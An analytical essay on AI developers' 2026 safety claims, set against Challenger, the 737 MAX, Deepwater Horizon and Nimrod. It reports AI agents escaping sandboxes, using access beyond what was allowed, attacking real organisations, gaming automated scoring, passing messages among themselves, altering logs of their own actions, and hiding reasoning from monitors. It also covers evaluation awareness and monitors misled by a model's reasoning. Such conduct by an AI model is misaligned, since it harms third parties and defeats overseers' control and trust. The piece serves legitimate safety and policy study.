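Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical example. The company treated the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and found no sign that AI had doubled the pace of the company's research for a sustained period. It also reported that, without its usual safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Including this result suggests that the company wanted to do more than reassure readers.

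Developers can test abilities like these fairly directly. The risk of a catastrophe is more a matter of judgment, and Anthropic's judgment changed during 2026:

| Date | Subject | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
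| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

In April Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The summary of the June system card at first gave the risk rating as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. By mid-August the company had changed the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. In September Anthropic explained that the new rating reflected greater uncertainty since the incidents.

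The company therefore changed a published claim when evidence went against it. NASA did something similar in 1982, when it stopped counting on the booster joint's second seal, but it then granted a waiver and kept flying. A more pessimistic rating improves safety only if the organization also changes what it does.

### The rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine.

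Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, down from 39 percent for Mythos 5 and about the same as Opus 5.5.

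This is a large improvement, but Anthropic had already called the earlier model's misalignment risk "very low" in June. Either that rating was too confident, or breaking out of a weak sandbox has little to do with catastrophe and the 3.1 percent is only mildly reassuring.

Most of the argument for the rating comes from an earlier document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, describes the relevant part of the new card as a "delta", or change from the previous assessment (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The *Risk Report* divides the full case into eight claims. Among them are that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will do little harm, and that models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic does not know about and that affects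 their behaviour everywhere.

Anthropic supports the last of these with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. The second and third support only a verdict of "somewhat unlikely", so the overall verdict of "very unlikely" depends on the four being fairly independent. They probably overlap, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also comes from tests. If models behave better in tests than elsewhere, that weakens at least two of the four at once.

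The appeal to earlier models resembles NASA's appeal to earlier flights, and it is sound only if the next model is like the previous ones. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but the value of that review depends on whether Claude is trustworthy, which is the point in dispute.

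### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It may appear in the model's answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Researchers can sometimes also find signs of it in the model's internal activity when the written text doesn't mention it.

Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in one evaluation a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

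A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of a test changed its model's behavior, using an automated review of the model's internal activity. The review linked such awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

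Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. Suppose also that a safe model always passes a certain test, while a dangerous one always passes if it recognises the test and passes 20 percent of the time if it does not.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Reader's estimate of danger after a pass |
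|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.2% |
| 43% of the time | 54% | 5.7% |
| 96% of the time | 97% | 9.7% |

In the last row, the test gives almost no evidence about whether a model is safe, because safe and dangerous models produce nearly the same result. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were weak evidence for the same reason. The table shows a bad case, since a real model might recognise a test and still fail it. Neither published percentage measures the quantity assumed in the first column. Still, repeating the test would add little evidence if the model recognised it every time.

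If developers cannot fully trust tests before release, they can watch models at work. They usually have a second AI system read the model's actions, its chain of thought or both. AISI's December report found that this was becoming harder too:

- GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved mathematics problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems worth about 6 minutes at most.
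- When testers told recent models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, the models did so more reliably than older ones. They still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent.

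The 45 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. It leaves out runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of the model's runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. AISI had also turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The trend is more worrying. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than they expected.

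### The test that Anthropic thought was sealed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

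Anthropic wrote that neither company had known about the open connection before this review. This is believable because Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and told the affected organisations four days later. It could have kept quiet, since the two it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. But nobody had properly checked whether the tests were sealed. Anthropic conceded that it would have found the problem sooner by testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search.

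Anthropic told the public in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its reason was that Claude had believed its targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

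The Rogers Commission had the same difficulty with Lawrence Mulloy, since the main evidence of what he had believed was his own word. But no commission could rerun the night before the launch with different evidence. Anthropic could do this with Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package on a public site during its exercise. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited what it saw:

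- Making it clearer that the setting was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of the evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.
- When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

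Anthropic called this pattern "biased reasoning", and in a person it would count as motivated belief. The experiments are good evidence that the model's stated view of its surroundings did not control its actions, but weaker evidence that the model in some sense knew the truth. Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The incident also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, that models behave better when they suspect a test. In its written reasoning, the model treated the setting as simulated and used that to justify an attack on real systems. Anthropic suggested that, because many of its training tasks are simulations, models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

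The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's AI safety monitors, which was designed to catch sabotage and recklessness. When Anthropic later ran the record through the monitor, it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. With the model's written reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as if nothing real was at stake, much as Thiokol's revised recommendation reassured the managers at Marshall.

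### What Anthropic's staff had believed about Mythos 5

Anthropic said its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Its account of choosing which version to release suggests how staff came to accept a less well-behaved model.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. It left the exercises out of the second version because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake based on imperfect information.

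This account fits the pattern of motivated belief, with no sign that anyone thought the model was dangerous. Staff had a reason to prefer one version and accepted a harmless explanation for its worse results. Thiokol also gave "within past experience" as one of its reasons for accepting the O-ring damage on flight 51-C. The comparison is only partly fair to Anthropic, since small differences between runs are often noise and its staff had little evidence at the time that the exercises worked. The company also volunteered the story, which readers could not otherwise have learned.

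AISI also trusted its set-up too much when testing the same model, Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access for a cybersecurity test, on the usual assumption that the model would keep to its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI made the incident public in August and paused its riskiest tests. By October it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI is an independent tester with no model to sell, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain this kind of misplaced trust.

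### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is different because some of its staff had seen warning signs. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) began leaving messages for one another in May, in a shared part of the company's research systems. It says an internal team noticed the messages around 26 May, along with instances of forbidden internet access.

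On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move around the network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the system they used to communicate. OpenAI took that system offline, blocked the routes it knew of and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

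OpenAI wrote that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that the message board existed or what it meant. If so, at least three groups held different beliefs. One team had seen agents break the rules, the on-call staff had judged the behaviour tolerable, and the leaders thought they were dealing with a narrower security problem. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

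According to The Decoder, an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we ..." That description also fits Diane Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance. In early July OpenAI found a local cause, fixed it and carried on within three days. However, nothing in OpenAI's report shows that managers formally redefined escapes as acceptable, as NASA did with O-ring erosion, and a few weeks is a short time for a group's standards to drift. The on-call decision of 27 June could also have been a single misjudgment.

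OpenAI's training may have made the behaviour more likely. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found that training had sometimes rewarded models that exploited flaws in their environment to finish a task.

Almost all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that OpenAI had not realised were impossible. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring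 worked.

But the investigators studied only the agents, not the staff. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's own inquiry were outside their scope, and they did not see the company's report before it was published. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it stood by its conclusions. But it admitted that it had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

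The evidence has another weakness that the evidence in the Boeing and BP inquiries did not have. AI agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in making small changes in places.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this. OpenAI has conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That qualification is partly fair, because nobody in May could have known which company the agents would attack. But the alert of 27 June and the decision not to stop the test both came before the attack, and the responders knew then that agents were moving through the network without permission. The court will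 probably have to decide how much more they needed to foresee. Documents may show what OpenAI's staff thought at the time, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve internal records.

### How quickly the companies told people

Both companies were slow to inform some of the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal holding data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police had marked the tip as spam and objected that Anthropic took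 two months to detect and report it.

A delay is concealment only if someone knew about the incident and withheld it. The Philadelphia complaint covers both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to report, so at least part of the delay came from not looking. In the Australian case, the gap between June and September does not show when OpenAI's staff found out. OpenAI was much quicker to report the Hugging Face incident. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public the day after that.

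Other conduct counts in OpenAI's favour. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

Shelving a model is stronger evidence of sincerity than publishing a list, because it costs money and helps competitors. The list is harder to interpret because it came after a public scandal, when state attorneys general were already asking for documents. A company in that position has reason to disclose incidents before others find them. Still, outsiders learned about incidents from the list, whereas Boeing's customers didn't learn about the faulty cockpit alert until after the Lion Air crash.

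### Employees who doubt the strongest models

Anthropic's published ratings represent the company's view, and not all of its employees share its confidence. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop.

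In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic contradicted the employees. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back.

The report does not show that Anthropic disbelieved its rating of Mythos 5.2. The doubts concern stronger models that the public cannot use, and someone could consistently think Mythos 5.2 is low-risk but its successor is not. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources cannot establish how common the worry is. But the doubts matter for safety claims about models in internal use, because a company that runs a powerful model on its own systems is already exposed to some of the model's risks. OpenAI was in July, when agents also broke into its infrastructure.

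These employees are in a better position than Roger Boisjoly and Robert Ebeling were, because their objections have become public before any catastrophe. If one happened, investigators would have a dated record of doubts inside both companies about their strongest models, and executives could not easily say that nobody had told them.

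## Which lessons carry over to AI developers' claims

The catastrophe these employees fear has not happened, so any comparison with Challenger, the 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon has to rest on smaller incidents and AI developers' own documents. These contain enough detail to check whether the developers are making the same mistakes.

### Five mechanisms in the AI record

The clearest parallel is a safety argument that depends entirely on an untested assumption. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, which nobody tested with all the alarms sounding. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests assumed that there was no connection to the internet, which nobody properly checked. Such assumptions make sincere error very likely, because people who don't notice they are assuming something have no doubts to suppress. AI developers also rely on a much larger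 assumption, that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well in use, though they have begun to study whether this is true.

Anthropic's appeal to its experience with earlier models somewhat resembles NASA's habit of treating past successes as proof of safety. Unlike the NASA officials, Anthropic also cites other evidence and warns that the next model may differ. That warning should make sincere error somewhat less likely, but it may not change how safe staff feel. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, near misses made people feel safer even when their estimate of the risk stayed the same.

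There is less evidence that developers have gradually come to accept anomalies. OpenAI's standards had only weeks to slip before the attack on Hugging Face, whereas NASA's had years. Anthropic publicly raised its risk rating in August rather than explaining the problem away. However, it has since released models rated "low" where it had earlier reported "very low", which may be acceptable under its policy. If the risk ratings kept rising and each release had its own good explanation, the sequence would start to resemble the history of the O-rings, and staff could sincerely approve every step.

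No clear case has emerged of a developer repeating a safety test until it got the result it wanted, but ordinary development makes this easy to do by accident. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose AI, a company that finds an unacceptable risk should add safeguards and assess the model again. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing each round of tests by luck, and the changes between rounds fix nothing, its chance of passing at least once in *n* rounds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 49 percent for three rounds and 67 percent for five. Staff who saw only the last round could sincerely believe that the fixes had worked. Developers sometimes accept bad news, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

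OpenAI has so far only been accused of withholding information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, though the two counts may define an incident differently. Even if the state is right, withholding information from investigators after an attack reveals little about what OpenAI's staff believed before it, just as BP's false figures for the oil leak reveal little about what its staff believed before the disaster. Withholding information within a company is more relevant to sincere error, because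 it leaves senior people confident for the wrong reasons, as Jesse Moore was about the O-rings.

### Where the comparison fails

NASA and Boeing had engineering standards to depart from. NASA's design allowed no O-ring erosion, and FAA guidance held that no single failed part should cause a catastrophe. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, and the EU code describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". An engineer who waives a rule knows it exists. Without such a rule, sincere error is more likely, and investigators will find it harder to prove that anyone knew better.

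AI models also change much faster than shuttles or airliners. Anthropic published ratings for new models in five different months between April and November 2026, while NASA flew essentially the same booster joint for almost five years. Rapid change gives staff less time to get used to a particular fault. But it makes experience with the last model less useful for judging the next one, so on balance it probably makes sincere error more likely.

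An AI model, unlike an O-ring, might behave better because engineers are inspecting it. In the older cases, more testing would nearly always have helped. But if a model recognises tests, careful staff could follow every procedure and still get a falsely reassuring result, and more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in it.

The last difference is that AI developers publish many of their own doubts, which makes outsiders less likely to be misled. The effect on the developers themselves is less certain, because people can record a doubt and then feel that they have dealt with it. NASA recorded its doubts about the joint's second seal in 1980, but managers went on relying on that seal for years.

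### Which remedies work on a sincere believer

Unlike penalties for lying, the remedies below could work on people who believe what they are saying. But the evidence from aviation, drilling and NASA is lopsided, because inquiries follow accidents and nobody investigates a launch that a good rule stopped. The record is therefore better evidence of how a remedy can fail than of how often it succeeds.

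Setting the pass mark before a test is promising because people have to choose it before they know whether the test will meet it. The Macondo crew had no written pass mark for the pressure test. BP had set a rule in advance for when to measure the cement, but the rule depended on fluid losses, which could not show whether the cement had sealed. NASA had a strict standard for erosion and relaxed it once damage appeared. A criterion therefore has to measure the actual danger, and any change to it has to be easy to notice.

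SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, makes it easier to notice when AI developers change their safety commitments. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it (*Business and Professions Code* section 22757.12). If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

A criterion can still fail if its wording is vague. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune also reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law mostly requires companies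 to choose their own plan and be honest about it. OpenAI may have sincerely read its rule in the way that suited it, which a clearer rule would have prevented.

Putting the burden of proof on those who want to proceed matters most when the evidence is unclear. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. Under NASA's usual practice, contractors had to show that their hardware was ready, so inconclusive data should have delayed the launch. But that practice had not stopped earlier flights with a damaged joint, because Lawrence Mulloy could both impose a launch constraint and waive it. Someone who already believes a system is safe will think they have met the burden of proof. The EU code has the same weakness, since a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, but the company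 itself decides whether they are.

Outside reviewers are harder to persuade because they need not share the organisation's belief that its system is safe. The best evidence comes from the separate team that tested NASA's flight software, whose work Feynman admired, though the team was still part of the shuttle programme. But on the 737 MAX, Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the ten-second test result, and the FAA never received it. News of the stronger MCAS also did not reach the FAA officials who set pilot training, although other FAA staff had seen it in flight. Reviewers need independence and raw results, and their findings have to reach whoever makes the decision.

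The *Code of Practice for GPAI* goes some way towards this:

- Companies give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks.
- The office receives the full report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them.
- After release, outside evaluators can generally study the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. The company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

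Random selection stops a company from choosing its best examples, but five samples is very few. If a model misbehaved in 10 percent of runs, all five samples would show no misbehavior 59 percent of the time.

Roger Boisjoly argued openly against launching Challenger and still lost. In a survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew that Transocean commissioned in March 2010, 46 percent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Protection from reprisals would have done more for someone like Ben Powers than for Boisjoly. Powers, an engineer at Marshall, thought it was too cold to launch but felt he could not go over his superior's head. Dissenters may not persuade a manager committed to a decision, but they can reach someone higher up who has less at stake.

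*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report dangers, and protects employees who disclose them. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from that protection. This leaves a gap, because outside firms build some of the tests developers rely on, and Boisjoly worked for a contractor.

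Publishing failures has also had mixed results. The FAA's warning after the Lion Air crash helped the Ethiopian Airlines crew identify the problem, but too late to prevent their crash. Transocean's account of its North Sea near miss apparently never reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. NASA had the full Rogers report on Challenger, but before it lost Columbia it was still treating earlier safe landings as evidence of safety.

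In a better example from AI, Anthropic apparently sincerely believed its tests were sealed, then discovered its own models' break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to check. This is only one case, but no other remedy has worked so directly among AI developers.

SB 53 makes limited use of this remedy. According to the same Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code is broader. Under it, a near miss may be a reason to revise the case for a model's safety.

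### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests or analysis, so a reviewer can see what the conclusion depends on. Operators of petrochemical plants and some other hazardous facilities have to submit one to a regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). Anthropic's August risk report, with its eight supporting claims, has much the same form.

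The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people preparing it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

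The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review's finding quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, so it was not rushed. Earlier incidents should also have served as a "wake up call", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", which covers both sincere and insincere authors. The complacent ones are the greater worry here, because they could have believed everything they wrote. Nimrod's 30 years of flying persuaded them that the aircraft was safe, much as 24 safe flights had persuaded NASA's managers about the shuttle.

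Sujan and colleagues cite work by Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, among studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that she had given the Nimrod too much weight, and that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented an accident that never happened. He is right that this is hard to prove, but for the same reason defenders cannot show that safety cases work.

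The document's purpose probably matters more than its format. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the judge Lord Cullen, who said after a British rail disaster that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". One way to encourage such thinking is to make writers list the weaknesses in their own case, which greatly reduced bias in Babcock and Loewenstein's bargaining experiments. The EU code similarly requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If Nimrod engineers had been required to describe such conditions, they might at least have looked for a source of fire.

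### How the law treats sincerity

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a company cannot escape liability by showing only that it believed what it said. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The Assembly analysis shows that legislators added the good-faith exception as a late concession, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

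*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined if they "intentionally or negligently" break the relevant rules, or if they give the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks. The table compares how these laws and the fraud rule in the BP case would probably treat a false and important safety claim. The EU column assumes that the company made the claim in reply to a Commission request.

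| What the speaker believed | US securities fraud requiring scienter | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was true, on good evidence | No liability | No liability | No fine |
| It was true, after ignoring or explaining away evidence | Liable only if severely reckless | Liable if the belief was unreasonable | Fine possible if negligent |
| It might well be false | Liable if at least severely reckless | Probably liable | Fine possible |
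| It was false | Liable | Liable | Fine possible |

The second row matters most. Under a fraud rule, many companies that carelessly believe their own false safety claims escape liability, while the newer laws give companies a reason to check what they believe. But courts will struggle to decide what was reasonable in a field with no settled standard, and they will usually have to judge this after something has gone wrong, when hindsight makes the danger look obvious.

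California's suit against OpenAI may not settle the question, because its title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The complaint also leaves the company's state of mind open. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, but also that it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI could only have ignored signs it had noticed, and the state will need internal records to show whether it noticed them.

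European regulators have started asking for such records. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Companies still have a reason to sign the code of practice, because regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

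The US government has relied on promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. The deadlines followed in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

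The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing. Their value will depend on whether they can examine raw test results and question the assumptions behind them. Michael Teal defended the 737 MAX by pointing out that it had completed certification. An auditor who checks only that a developer has completed its own process would offer the same reassurance.
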